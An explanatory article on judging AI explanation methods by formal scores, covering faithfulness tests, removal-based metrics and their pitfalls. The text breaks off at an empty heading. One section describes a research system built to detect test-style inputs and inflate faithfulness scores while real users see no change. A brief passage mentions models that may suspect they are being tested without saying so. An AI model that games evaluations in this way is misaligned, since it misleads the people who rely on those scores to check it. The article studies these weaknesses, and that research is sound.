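# Evaluating explanations of AI models without human subjects, and whether explanations should match what users expect

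## What does it mean to evaluate an explanation without people?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain to people why an AI model gave a particular output or how the model works inside. Most modern models, including large language models, turn inputs into outputs through millions or billions of learned numbers, and people can't understand a model just by reading those numbers. Researchers have therefore developed methods that produce explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that two methods can give conflicting explanations for the same model and the same input. Anyone who uses these methods therefore needs a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. One way is to run an experiment with people. Another is functionally-grounded evaluation, which computes a score by a formal measure without human subjects.

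Take a bank whose model screens loan applications (the case and its numbers are invented). The model rejects an applicant who earns 30,000 a year, owes 12,000 and started her job eight months ago. Three methods explain the rejection:

- A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance: debts −0.5, time in job −0.3, income +0.1, where a minus sign means a push towards rejection.
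- A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input for which the model would have answered differently: with debts of 7,000 and everything else the same, the model would have approved the loan.
- A written explanation puts a reason into words: the applicant owes a lot for someone who has only just changed jobs.

The applicant would probably prefer the counterfactual, because it gives her something to do. An auditor looking for discrimination would rather have the attribution, since it covers every column of the data. A clerk who has to phone the applicant may prefer the sentence. These preferences don't show whether an explanation is true of the model. A computer can partly check the counterfactual by giving the model the same application with debts of 7,000 and seeing whether it approves, and the attribution by setting the debts to some neutral value and seeing how far the score moves.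 The sentence is harder to check, since someone first has to turn it into a prediction about what the model would do with other applicants. None of these checks measures whether the applicant understood the explanation.

### Three levels of evaluation

The usual way of sorting such tests is by who takes part and what the participants do. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed this scheme in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, where they complained that the field largely relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

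Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the people who would use them, in the real task or part of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations, or students use a homework-hint system and then take a test. Experimenters judge the explanations by the result of the task, such as errors caught or facts discovered. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a comparison with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task. At the bank, loan officers would review real applications, some with explanations and some without, and the experimenter would count the bad decisions they failed to catch.

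Human-grounded evaluation also tests explanations on people, usually lay people, but with a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants may pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output from the input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In a recent human-grounded study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), twelve participants from the crowdsourcing site Prolific evaluated explanations of a model's verdicts on factual claims. They saw the claim, two evidence documents, the verdict with the model's certainty, and three explanations neutrally labelled A, B and C. Automatic scores had already determined which explanations they saw, because the researchers had used those scores to choose the one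 language model that generated all the explanations.

Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a proxy, a score computed in place of measuring the human outcome of interest. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) cites an experiment on images of handwritten digits in which researchers masked the features that an attribution method ranked as important and recorded how far the model's accuracy fell. Other proxies are cruder, such as the number of features in the explanation.

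Simplified tasks with people are also proxies, according to *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). A participant in a forward-simulation study has to attend to the explanation, whereas someone making real decisions with an AI assistant can ignore it. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) found a clear lack of studies that test real users on real tasks, and argued that results from mock tasks do not generalise to high-responsibility work.

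### Why leave people out, and on what condition

Doshi-Velez and Kim give mostly practical reasons for evaluating explanations without people. Even a simple human study takes time, money and ethics approval, which may be more than a machine-learning researcher can manage. Some methods are too immature to justify a study yet. In some settings, an experiment on people would be unethical.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects further reasons from other researchers. Critics say that crowdsourcing sites pay their workers badly. Changing a few parameters of an explanation method can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than any study with people could cover. People may also favour simple explanations close to what they already expected over those that reflect the model better. Unlike the other problems, this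 last one would remain even with a bigger budget.

By 2026, scale had become a more pressing reason to evaluate explanations without people, because AI agents were producing explanations too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes manual judgement as impractical for such automated research. It instead tests whether its system can reproduce human researchers' explanations of the parts inside language models, taken from six earlier studies.

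Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate once somebody has validated the proxy on people, a condition researchers often forget. In one of their sample experiments, a researcher shows that a new method gives sparser models than its rivals, assuming that "someone has run human experiments to show that the regularizer is appropriate" (a regularizer is the quantity the method tries to keep small, here the number of features in use). At the bank, a claim that a three-feature explanation beats a ten-feature one needs an earlier study in which people did better with three. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow exceptions when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. The first exception is wide, since almost any method is immature when it is first published.

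Most explainability papers do not include a user study. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few convincing examples, and 22% ran a user study. Of those user studies, 23% involved domain experts, or about 5% of all the papers. The share with a user study does not appear to have grown since. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its answers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a much larger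 set of 18,254 papers and found 128 with a human study, or 0.7%.

These figures measure different things. Suh and colleagues looked for human studies only among the 253 papers whose wording suggested human involvement, so they may have missed some. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out the human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. A paper without its own study can still meet the condition by relying on someone else's. But few such studies exist, and they do not always support the proxy. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), correctness scores alone were not a sufficient guide to how well people understood.

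Sometimes an explanation can't be validated against people because nobody knows the right answer. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't mention it. For such cases, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) proposes a substitute task whose answer can be checked. The tool has to explain why a model did something unusual, and the researchers then change the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. They concede that a good score is not useful in itself, since anyone who can query the model could run the changed prompt directly. Its value depends on how much the causes that a changed prompt can reveal overlap with the causes people want the tools to find. This is a version of Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition in which that overlap replaces validation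 on people.

### A table of tasks and methods

A proxy that suits one use may be worthless for another. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed using a large table to find out which proxies suit which uses. It would have a row for each real-world task and a column for each explanation method, and each cell would record how well people did at that task with that method. In their example, a cell records how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

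Given enough cells, one could apply matrix factorisation, the technique behind many film-recommendation systems. It assigns each task i a short list of numbers t(i) and each method j a list m(j) of the same length, and chooses them so that the product of the two lists comes close to the observed result:

M(i, j) ≈ t(i) · m(j)

The fitted numbers would then predict how well a method might do on a task where nobody has tried it. More importantly, each position in the lists is a hidden factor that may explain why some methods suit some tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim guess at what these factors could be. For tasks, they suggest whether the user needs a general pattern or the reason for one decision, how much time and expertise the user has, and which part of the problem nobody has managed to specify. For methods, they suggest the kind and number of units in the explanation (such as raw features or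 whole example cases), how the units fit together, and how the explanation handles uncertainty. If the number of units turned out to matter greatly to a clinician at the bedside but hardly at all to a scientist with days to spend, length would be a reasonable proxy only for bedside use.

Each cell requires an experiment in a real application, which is the most expensive kind of evaluation, so Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested first testing the guessed factors with lay people on simulated tasks. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reduced the cost further by using simulated users to look for links between properties and tasks, then checking those links with real users. Of 17 effects, 7 held for the real users overall and 13 for the better-performing half.

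### Faithfulness and plausibility

The debate centers on two properties of an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness, also called fidelity or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility, sometimes called coherence, is how well an explanation agrees with what people expect or find convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confused the two and should measure them separately.

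A set of doctored photographs shows how an explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or plausible without being faithful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption in the bottom left corner. Suppose the caption always names the right object during training, and the model learns to rely on it. The model is then shown a captioned photograph of a cab, and a heatmap is used to mark the regions that mattered. A heatmap that marks the caption is faithful, but most people would find it odd, because a printed word is not what makes something a cab. A heatmap that marks the vehicle looks sensible but is wrong about the model. If the captions had been too unreliable to learn from, the model would have had to use the vehicle, and the same heatmap would have been both plausible and faithful.

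Written explanations carry the same risk. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a system in which a separate component, trained on reasons that people wrote, writes an explanation for each prediction. This training rewards reasons that sound human, but doesn't guarantee that they reflect how the model made the prediction. They also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

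Jacovi and Goldberg think a human judge could not spot a faulty explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues note that when a heatmap looks strange, inspecting it cannot show whether the fault lies with the model or with the method that produced the heatmap.

Even an unfaithful explanation can improve users' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that marks random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the heatmap looks sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the heatmap does not reflect how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness.

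This is compatible with Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition, despite the apparent conflict, because the two concern different claims. Whether an explanation is faithful is a fact about the model, so users cannot decide it by vote. But a faithfulness score is only a proxy for whether faithful explanations help people, and it needs validating like any other proxy.

Faithfulness is hard to measure without people, though, because there is no record of the model's "true reasoning" to compare an explanation with. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on one or more of three assumptions: that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs if it makes similar decisions on them, and that parts of an input contribute independently of each other. None of these assumptions holds strictly, so a critic who looks hard enough can nearly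 always find an input on which a method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness to be measured by degree, for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than as a yes or no.

### The measures in use

Dembinsky and colleagues made the largest inventory of functionally-grounded measures. They found 362 papers that proposed a measure or a variant of one, and sorted the results into 41 groups. They assign the groups to seven desired properties:

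- parsimony: how short or simple the explanation is
- plausibility
- coverage: whether every output gets an explanation
- faithfulness, under the name fidelity
- stability, under the name continuity: how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly
- consistency: whether the same input gets the same explanation twice
- efficiency: how quickly, and for how many kinds of model, the method works

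They also rank the groups by how much access a measure needs, from seeing only the explanation to being able to alter the model or build a special test case.

| What the measure needs | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation and the input | 13 | Count the features in the explanation |
| The model's outputs or internal activity | 13 | Check that a counterfactual really changes the output |
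| Changed inputs | 7 | Remove features in order of their stated importance |
| A changed model | 6 | Scramble the model's learned numbers and see whether the explanation changes |
| Special data or a special model | 2 | Compare the explanation with an answer fixed in advance |

Faithfulness has the most groups, 18 fully and 3 partly, and they cover every level of access. Plausibility follows with 12, nearly all of which need at most the explanation, the input and the model's outputs. Coverage and consistency have two groups each, and efficiency has one. Dembinsky and colleagues take the variety of faithfulness measures as evidence that nobody agrees on how to quantify it, so a high count doesn't mean that a property is easy to measure. Few measures of any kind come with a threshold for what counts as good.

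The number of groups is also a poor guide to how widely they are used. The group with the most papers (119) compares explanations with a reference answer. In some of these papers the reference is a synthetic pattern, and in others it is the parts of the input that human annotators marked. This group counts towards both faithfulness and plausibility, although Dembinsky and colleagues warn that agreement with human marks tends to reflect plausibility.

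Nauta and colleagues had earlier proposed a finer scheme of twelve properties, known as Co-12. Six concern the content of an explanation (correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity), three its presentation (compactness, composition and confidence) and three its user (context, coherence and controllability). Correctness is their term for faithfulness, and coherence their term for plausibility. The papers they reviewed measured coherence more often than correctness, and coherence was one of the two properties measured most often. Of these papers, 73 measured only one property, frequently coherence. Dembinsky and colleagues left out several of the twelve. One was controllability, the extent to which a user can interact with an explanation. The only measurement they found for it required a user.

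Dembinsky and colleagues last searched the literature on 15 January 2025, and their inventory fits some kinds of explanation much better than others. Twenty-five of its groups apply to feature attributions. For written explanations, they found direct support in the literature for only two, though they think another fifteen could be adapted. Research had already shifted away from feature attribution by then. Among the 2023 and 2024 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 18% dealt with feature attribution, 19% with the internal mechanisms of networks and 31% with explanations in terms of higher-level concepts. The inventory has six groups with direct support for concept-based explanations.

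## How is faithfulness measured by changing the input?

If part of the input mattered to a model, removing it should change the output. The most widely used tests of faithfulness apply this idea to feature attributions, as in the earlier experiment with handwritten digits. These tests don't require anyone to know the right explanation in advance.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned the idea into two scores for image classifiers. The deletion score takes four steps:

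1. Sort the pixels by the importance that the attribution gives them.
2. Set the most important pixels to black, a small batch at a time.
3. After each batch, record the probability that the model gives to the class it originally chose.
4. When the whole image is black, plot these probabilities against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

In symbols, let x(k) be the image after k of n batches and p the model's probability for the original class:

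deletion = area under p(x(k)) plotted against k/n, for k = 0, 1, …, n

A small area is good because it means the probability fell sharply early on. Suppose a photograph has four regions (the numbers are invented). Removing them in the order ranked by one attribution gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, for an area of 0.30. Using a second attribution's order gives 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10, for an area of 0.61, so the first attribution ranked the important regions earlier.

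Insertion runs the other way. It starts from a blurred copy of the image, y(0), and restores the original pixels in order of importance:

insertion = area under p(y(k)) plotted against k/n, for k = 0, 1, …, n

Here a large area is good. Researchers can calculate both scores in different ways. Some studies stop after removing or restoring 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). The first few batches strongly influence both scores, according to *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021).

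Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the scores together with their attribution method, RISE, which scored best on both. On the photo collection ImageNet, with the classifier ResNet50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727. Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a network's internal activity, had 0.123 and 0.677. RISE covers random parts of an image and gives a pixel more importance the higher the model's output is when that pixel is visible. This gives it some advantage in a test that also covers pixels and measures the output.

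### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed a similar pair of scores as part of a benchmark of seven datasets. Let x be the text, r the highlighted words, and m the model's probability for the class it predicted from the full text:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

In an invented example, a model scores a film review as 0.90 positive. The score falls to 0.40 without the highlighted word "wonderful" and to 0.80 with only that word. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the word, 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only the word, 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed the word. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value is better, since it means the word alone nearly reproduces the original score.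 Some later papers reverse the sign.

Both formulas need a definite set of highlighted words, but an attribution gives every word a number. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compute the scores for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and average them. They also report the result for a random ranking, which helps because the raw numbers are hard to interpret alone. LIME is an attribution method that fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. On film reviews, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random rankings. On a set of yes-or-no questions, LIME was again the best of three methods, but it scored only 0.028, against 0.000 for random rankings.

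### Infidelity

Deletion and comprehensiveness use only the order of the importance numbers. An attribution that gives "wonderful" 0.45 gets the same result as one that gives it 0.10, provided the word stays at the top. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that tests the numbers themselves:

infidelity = average over I of ( Φ · I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

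Φ is the list of importance numbers, f is the model's output and I is a change to the input, drawn at random from a collection that the tester chooses. The product Φ · I is the fall in output that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. In the review, a word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. Removing "wonderful" lowers the output by 0.50. The squared error, where lower is better, is 0.0025 for an importance of 0.45 (a miss of 0.05) and 0.16 for an importance of 0.10 (a miss of 0.40).

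The result depends on which changes are in the collection. Yeh and colleagues proved that the best possible attribution method differs between collections. If each change nudges a single feature by a tiny amount, the best method is the gradient, meaning how fast the output moves as the feature moves. If each change removes one feature completely, the best method is to measure each feature's importance by removing it. If each change removes a random group of features, with group sizes weighted in a particular way, the best method is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over all the groups it could join. Low infidelity therefore shows that an attribution predicts the model's response to one kind of change, and other kinds need separate tests.

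### Where removal misleads

Removing part of an input creates a kind of input that the model never saw in training. A photograph with a region blacked out does not look like an ordinary photograph, and a review without its key words may not be grammatical. If the output then changes sharply, the model may have relied on the missing part, or the change may be due only to the strangeness of the input.

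In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) blacked out pixels for the image classifier VGG-16, once in the order given by Grad-CAM and once in random order. The output fell faster with the random order, so it counted as the better explanation under this test, even though a random order contains no information about the model. Petsiuk and colleagues had noticed a likely cause when they designed RISE. Covering pixels independently of each other can swing a model's confidence even when the image changes only slightly, so they used large smooth patches instead. A heatmap also usually marks a connected region, so blacking out that region does less of this accidental damage than blacking out scattered pixels.

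Redundant features cause a different error, even on inputs that the model handles well. Suppose a model outputs max(a, b), the larger of two features, and a = b = 1. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither matters, although removing both lowers the output to 0. The same thing happens in a review that contains both "wonderful" and "superb". Removing features in sequence helps somewhat, since the curve drops once both words are gone. But an explanation that names only "wonderful" gets a comprehensiveness of zero, even if that word alone would have produced the same prediction.

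The score also depends on what replaces the removed part. At the bank from the earlier example, the rejected applicant owes 12,000. Setting her debts to zero might turn the rejection into an approval, which would make an attribution that ranks debts first look right. If the average applicant also owes 12,000, setting her debts to the average changes nothing, and the same attribution seems wrong. Neither value correctly represents having no information about her debts.

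Images have the same problem. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region restored on a plain background for a balloon. For insertion, they used a blurred background to avoid sharp edges around the restored regions, and found that this raised the scores of all methods. For deletion, they kept a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Readers cannot compare these scores with those from papers that use different fillers.

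### Retraining and its costs

Testers can make the altered inputs familiar to a model by training it on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this procedure as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones could not replace. On artificial data, where the researchers knew which features were informative, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to be removed too.

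ROAR takes a lot of computing because it requires training a new model for each attribution method and each level of removal. The original benchmark repeated each training five times. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repeats, which makes 120 training runs. That was too much computing for its researchers to do on ImageNet, so they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images.

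Retraining also worsens the problem of redundancy. A new model trained without *a* can learn to use *b*, even if the original model used only *a*. Accuracy may therefore not fall until every copy of the information has been removed, as the ROAR paper acknowledges. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), retrained models kept their full accuracy without the 70% of pixels that three well-known attribution methods ranked highest. That could mean the methods were poor, or that the other 30% of pixels were enough for a model trained on them alone.

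Another weakness is that the shape of the removed area can carry information. If an attribution marks the outline of a cat in every cat picture, removing those pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole, and the new model can learn to recognise the hole. Accuracy then stays high, so the attribution gets a bad score for being precise. Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022, and their alternative, ROAD, fills in the missing pixels more carefully and doesn't require retraining. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD both favour blurry heatmaps. The same bias had appeared with ROAR in the 2021 study of fine-grained explanations, where the study's own method trailed two others slightly and smoothing its heatmaps was enough to close the gap.

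### Training on random gaps

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it a little further, on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. Because the missing parts don't depend on any explanation, the same copy can be used to evaluate every attribution method, and the shape of the gaps can't reveal the class.

The test must also remove no more of the input than the copy was trained to handle. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches and the copy was trained with up to 100 missing (the numbers are invented). If an explanation marks 400 patches as important and the tester wants to remove half of them, F-Fidelity removes only 100, picked at random from the 400, and records how much accuracy falls. For a matching score, it removes patches from the unimportant part under the same limit.

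To test whether this works better, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose order of quality they knew. They added increasing amounts of noise to the output of an established attribution method, assuming that each noisier version is worse. They then checked how well each score, computed by removing the important pixels, recovered that order. In the table, 1 means the correct order and −1 the exact reverse (the original paper uses the opposite sign). The images come from CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs, and SmoothGrad-Squared is an attribution method based on gradients.

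| Score | Noisy versions of SmoothGrad-Squared | Noisy versions of Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For Grad-CAM, plain removal and ROAR ranked the explanations in nearly the reverse of the right order. When the unimportant pixels were removed instead, all four scores gave exactly the right order. On short film-review sentences, plain removal gave the right order without correction. How much unfamiliar inputs distort the scores evidently depends on the data, the model and the attribution method, so a tester can't know how much they matter in a given case without checking.

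This is good evidence against plain removal on images, but weaker evidence for F-Fidelity. People want a score that can rank two different methods that both look reasonable, which is harder than telling a heatmap from a noisier copy of itself. A more direct check, covered in the next section, uses a model whose workings the tester already knows.

F-Fidelity also shares a drawback with ROAR. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, object that a retrained model is no longer the model anyone wanted to explain. A lightly fine-tuned copy is closer to the original, but its answers to altered inputs still differ from the original's, because the fine-tuning was meant to change them. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on text with masked words and then using that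 same model for the real task. Performance did not fall on any of the 16 datasets tested. However, the developer has to plan for this in advance, so the method doesn't help an auditor examining a model already in use.

### Do the scores agree?

Even after a tester has dealt with all of this, different scores may still rank different methods first. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared attribution methods on ImageNet. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, compared with 0.28 for LRP and DeepLIFT, two methods that pass the output backwards through the network to the pixels. On deletion, where lower is better, LRP and DeepLIFT came first with 0.014, and RISE had 0.044.

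*RISE* presented the two scores as complementary, but they test the model on different kinds of images. Deletion starts from the real image, and its first steps, which strongly affect the score, stay close to that image. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image, where a few scattered clues from across the picture help more than one sharp detail. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) accordingly finds that deletion rewards sharp heatmaps and insertion rewards spread-out ones. The paper favors deletion because it stays near the input being explained.

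Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also conflict, and redundancy is enough to cause it. Take a model with three features, all equal to 1:

output = 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.3 × c

The full output is 0.9. One explanation highlights a and another highlights c.

| Highlighted feature | Output without it | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Output with it alone | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
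| a | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Explanation a is better by sufficiency, and c is better by comprehensiveness. The two metrics disagree because sufficiency measures whether the part of the input an explanation selects is enough for the model's prediction, while comprehensiveness measures whether the model could do without that part. The model is fully known and every number is exact, so the disagreement is not due to measurement error.

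Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove more generally that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They consider "faithful" an incomplete requirement, which whoever builds a score has to complete by choosing which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response by the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Many published scores differ only in these choices. Better measurement can't settle which score to use, so evaluators need to justify their choice by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

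Shanklin and colleagues try this out on loan refusals. Lenders in the United States must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision, and one bank has proposed a procedure for picking those reasons by their average contribution to the model's score. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open. For the applicant who owes 12,000, these choices could determine whether the letter mentions her debts or her eight months in the job.

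This position is more hopeful than some others. Shanklin and colleagues quote earlier researchers who judged some faithfulness scores too unreliable for real use, and others who doubted that faithfulness is a sensible goal for networks that process graphs. It is reasonable to ask for a justification for each choice, but often some choices will have none, as in the bank example. The honest course is then to report several scores and say where they conflict.

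### Raising the score without a better explanation

All these scores assume that the model treats altered inputs the same way as ordinary ones. Hsia and colleagues built a system that deliberately breaks this assumption. They started with an ordinary text classifier and an attribution method that highlights the top 10% of words. Then they trained a second model to detect whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words, or contains only the remaining words. This is easy on film reviews because fragments don't read like full reviews, and the detector was right 85 to 94% of the time.

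The combined system uses the original classifier when the text is complete. If it detects only the highlighted words, it reports full confidence in the predicted class, which makes sufficiency as good as possible. If it detects only the remaining words, it reports zero confidence in that class, which makes comprehensiveness as good as possible. Real users submit only complete texts, so they get the same predictions and explanations as before.

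| Highlighting method (film reviews) | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that control how much it draws on each word. The most damaging result is in the last row, where randomly chosen words, with the detector's help, scored well above the best method without that help. The classifier's performance did not change, so the usual check on whether a model still works would not have detected the problem.

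Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a score designed to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. EVAL-X gives the highlighted words to a separate judge model and checks whether it predicts the right class. The judge is trained on texts with random words masked, which might be expected to make the fragments reveal less about the class. One could still object that nobody would build a system that defeats these scores by accident.

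To get past this check, Hsia and colleagues highlighted the ten words in each review most typical of the classifier's predicted class in the training data. The judge reached 83.7% accuracy, against 92.5% for the classifier on complete reviews, a gap within the margin they had set for escaping detection. The highlights contain nothing about how the classifier works, because any classifier with the same predictions would have received the same ones. Random gaps had made the inputs familiar to the judge, but the test no longer measured whether the highlights reflected the classifier's workings.

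Deliberate cheating is probably rare. A more common risk is using the scores as training targets, which researchers already do. The 2023 paper on metric-aware regularizers builds insertion and deletion into the model's training, and *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* recommends searching for the explanation with the best faithfulness score. After training for deletion, a better score could mean that the model depends more clearly on the pixels its heatmap marks, or just that it has learned to lose confidence whenever part of a picture is black.

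## How can an explanation be checked when the right answer is known?

A model's true reasons are normally unknown, so removal tests infer what it relies on from how its output changes when the input is altered. Researchers can also build a case where the answer is known in advance. They can plant a cue in the data, train a model to depend on a shortcut, use a model simple enough to read, or write a function or network themselves. They then check whether the explanation matches the known answer.

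### Planted cues and shortcuts

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) added a rectangle to some pictures of handwritten digits, an empty circle to others and nothing to the rest. They then trained one network to identify the shape and another to read the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. A good attribution method should mark the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, even on the same picture. They tested the gradient and guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network and produces cleaner-looking heatmaps. Both methods marked the right object for each network.

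They also built a task from pairs of small photographs. One photograph showed an acorn, an espresso, a banana, an ice cream or a gondola, and the other came from one of five unrelated classes, such as baboon or payphone. The right answer was always the class from the first group, and the photographs' positions varied at random. After training, the heatmaps marked only the espresso in a pair that contained one. Networks without this training produced heatmaps that marked both photographs.

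Yona and Greenfeld judged these heatmaps by eye. A tester could instead compute the share of total importance that falls on the planted object. In a hypothetical example, a circle that covers 5% of the picture and receives 60% of the importance has twelve times the share it would get if importance were spread evenly.

A model may not use a planted cue, so the tester has to show that it does. For the shapes, 99% accuracy is good evidence, because a network that ignored the shape could only guess. The photographs leave more doubt, because that network was right about 77% of the time. It may have relied on something else for some images, so a heatmap that marked the baboon might have been correct. Even perfect accuracy would not prove that the network ignored the baboon, since it could use the baboon to work out which half to disregard. Replacing the baboon with a payphone and checking whether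 the output changes would help to settle this.

This check matters even more with a shortcut, because the model has a choice of cues. In the earlier example of captioned photographs, a model could recognise a cab from either the caption or the vehicle. A test with this design has three steps:

1. Train the model on photographs whose captions are always right.
2. Show it new photographs with wrong captions, and count how often it answers with the caption.
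3. On the photographs where it follows the caption, see whether the heatmap marks the caption.

Suppose the model follows the wrong caption in 950 of 1,000 photographs. On those 950, a heatmap that gives the caption no importance is wrong. If the model follows the caption in only 20, it has barely learned the shortcut, and a tester who skipped the second step would wrongly blame the attribution method for failing to find it.

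### Models that people can read

A tester can also take a model with a readable formula and run the explanation method as if the formula were hidden. Suppose the bank scores applicants like this, with money in thousands (the formula is invented):

score = 0.1 × income − 0.3 × debts + 0.05 × months in job

It approves anyone with a score above zero. The applicant from the earlier example earns 30, owes 12 and has been in her job for eight months, so her score is 3.0 − 3.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, and the bank rejects her. An attribution that gives importance to her postcode is wrong, because the formula doesn't contain it. But the formula doesn't settle how much importance her debts should have:

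| What the attribution measures | Income | Debts | Months in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the formula | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.05 |
| Weight × her value | 3.0 | −3.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight × her difference from the average applicant (40, 12 and 60) | −1.0 | 0 | −2.6 |

All three rows are exact. The gradient gives the first row. The third comes from integrated gradients, a method that compares an input with a chosen baseline, here the average applicant. It multiplies each feature's difference from the baseline by the average gradient between the baseline and the input. Her debts rank first in two rows but get a value of zero in the third, because she owes the same as the average applicant. A tester who treated the weights as the only right answer would mark a correct calculation by integrated gradients as a failure. Reading the model helps to catch errors, but the tester still has to decide which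 question the explanation should answer.

A formula like this one is also unusually easy to explain because each feature contributes independently of the others. A method can therefore score perfectly on it and still fail on a network with redundant features, such as the earlier model that outputs the larger of *a* and *b*.

### Functions and networks written to a specification

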